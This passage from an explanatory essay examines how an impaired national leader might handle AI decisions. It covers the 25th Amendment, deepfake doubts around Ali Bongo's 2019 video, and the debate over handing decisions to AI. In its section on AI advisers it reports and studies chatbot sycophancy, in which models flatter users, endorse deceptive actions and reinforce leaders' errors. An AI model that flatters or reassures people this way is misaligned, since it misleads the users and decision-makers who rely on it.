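Removing the leader would be difficult in the time available. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the vice president and most of the cabinet could transfer an American president's powers at once, but they would have to agree within hours. Wilson's and Brezhnev's colleagues did not remove them even after months or years of illness. China has no published procedure that outsiders could expect to work so quickly.

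### Where the comparison holds

The technical difficulty of AI makes any leader, healthy or impaired, more dependent on advisers. Hardly any president could check the testers' work himself, so impairment would take away little technical knowledge, but it would take away his ability to notice that two experts disagree, ask each what would change their mind, and spot a missing option. Kennedy did these things during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when he had aerial photographs to confirm the basic facts. An AI crisis might offer no evidence that a non-specialist could read, and whoever wrote the leader's one-page summary would have great influence over him if he were tired or confused.

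Impairment is also more dangerous when a decision must be made quickly. A leader would probably have more time to decide about advanced AI than to respond to a missile warning, but if his condition varies from day to day, he might not be at his better level of functioning at any point in a 48-hour period.

Some mistakes with AI would also be harder to undo than those in the earlier cases. Britain withdrew from Suez within weeks, and the Senate voted on Wilson's treaty a second time after four months. But once a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public or stolen, no government can recall every copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the weights, if an American company built one soon. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which the leaders themselves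 would have to approve.

Shared authority could limit the harm an impaired president does. A president generally can't override state laws on AI by executive order, as the research institute LawAI explains, and companies can challenge him in court. Deputies already do much of the work. The vice president promoted the administration's accord with the AI industry in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That month, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but left the legal definition to his science adviser, who had 60 days to draft it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). An impaired president could sign such an order without much harm because others would do the difficult part, but his deputies would still need him to settle their disagreements.

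Many delays caused by an impaired leader would be harmless. A law on AI in schools can wait a month, and a slow reply may even help if it gives testers more time. The effect of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Under the voluntary process of June 2026, a company may release its model if the government does not respond. Requiring approval before release would make a failure to respond safer, but it would not protect against a leader who approved everything.

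Policies that critics consider reckless are not evidence of impairment either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Healthy members of Trump's government share his view of regulation.

### Synthetic video and the case of Ali Bongo

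Gatekeepers have long written speeches and letters for ailing leaders, but until recently they needed the leader himself for anything the public would see or hear. Brezhnev had to stammer through his speeches himself. With AI, an aide can now produce a video of a leader speaking fluently and dozens of posts in his usual style. Software that checks a leader's speech for signs of decline would be useless if another program had written the words. Live press conferences and meetings with foreign leaders are much harder to fake, so a leader's avoidance of both for months would give observers better grounds for concern than any clip.

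People can also refuse to believe a genuine video. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018. Officials first blamed severe fatigue, and the vice president acknowledged the stroke only in December. Bongo was still recovering in Morocco when the government released a video of his New Year address, in which he slurred some words and did not move his right arm. Opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake, an imitation made with AI.

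On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station in Libreville, the capital of Gabon. They said President Ali Bongo's video address had strengthened doubts about whether he could do his job, and called on people to rise up. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours and killed two of the soldiers. Later that year Deeptrace, a company that detected synthetic video, reported that forensic analysis had found no evidence that the video had been manipulated. A stroke would also explain Bongo's slurred words and still arm.

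The video probably did not cause the coup attempt by itself. The Bongo family had ruled for more than 50 years, and the soldiers had other grievances. But after two months of evasive statements, people distrusted official news about the president, and the video, though real, made them more suspicious. The government might have calmed the country more by reporting his condition honestly in October than by releasing a better video in December.

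Bongo returned and remained president until August 2023, when the army overthrew him after a disputed election. The general who replaced him accused Bongo's wife and eldest son of having run the country in his name since the stroke, which they deny. The general had an obvious interest in making the accusation. If it is true, the people who mistakenly suspected that the video was fake were still right that someone else was governing.

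Leaders can exploit doubt about whether a recording is real. In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his staff had already confirmed that it was real. The video had nothing to do with his health, but a failing leader could dismiss a recording of his own confusion in the same way.

### AI as an adviser

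A chatbot that agrees with an impaired leader could make his decisions worse. AI researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company concluded that it had relied too much on users' short-term approval in training.

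Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

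Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). After short conversations with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect, but participants enjoyed them less and thought they were more biased.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and none had been chosen for impairment. Developers have since changed their models. The results still suggest a danger for a leader who can choose his own adviser, because he may prefer the one that makes his errors worse. A leader with anosognosia would be especially vulnerable, because he could ask a chatbot whether he was still fit for office, describe only his successes, and be reassured. This is inference, but Grayson gave Wilson much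 the same reassurance in April 1920.

A well-designed AI adviser could help an impaired leader. It could list the options a briefing had left out, remind him what he decided last week, and keep a record of what aides had told him. With Mao, such a record would have shown the Politburo which question he was answering. It would also show if a leader asked the same question five times in a morning. That would make it a kind of medical file, so his staff would have a strong reason to delete it or switch the system off.

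Whoever wrote the AI adviser's instructions would also become a gatekeeper. An aide could tell it not to upset the president or mention a certain rival, and those instructions might be harder to notice than Edith Wilson's handwriting on a memorandum.

There is little evidence on how heads of government use chatbots in a crisis. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted them for a second opinion, including on whether his government should do the opposite of what it planned. Seeking disagreement in this way is sensible. In March 2025, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Kyle's questions were low-stakes, and Kristersson's office said he did not share sensitive information.

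In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected Americans to get worse.

### Handing decisions to AI

If leaders can fail in these ways, it may seem safer to let a capable AI system make some decisions for them. In November 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to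 AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people should keep agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting them do more of people's work.

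The history of impaired leaders supports both sides of the debate over delegating crisis decisions to AI, to some extent. Supporters of delegation compare AI with self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show them to be safer. The same reasoning seems to apply to a sedated president with a few minutes to judge a warning, and Perimeter's designers had a related aim when they tried to spare Soviet leaders a hurried decision. But the statistics on cars come from millions of similar journeys, whereas crises like Suez are rare and differ from one another, so nobody could collect a comparable record for an AI system that managed them. An impaired leader would also be bad at deciding when to delegate and when to take control back, and delegation would require both decisions.

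Delegation can also happen without anyone choosing it. A leader who approved every recommendation from an AI system because he could no longer follow the alternatives would have handed over his decisions, much as Brezhnev did to his colleagues. His signatures would still make it look as if a human were in charge.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was useful because it ruled out letting a machine give the final order. But it did not restrict the use of AI to interpret warnings or recommend a response. It also set no standard for the person who decides, so a president too confused to understand an AI's recommendation could approve it and still comply with the agreement's wording.
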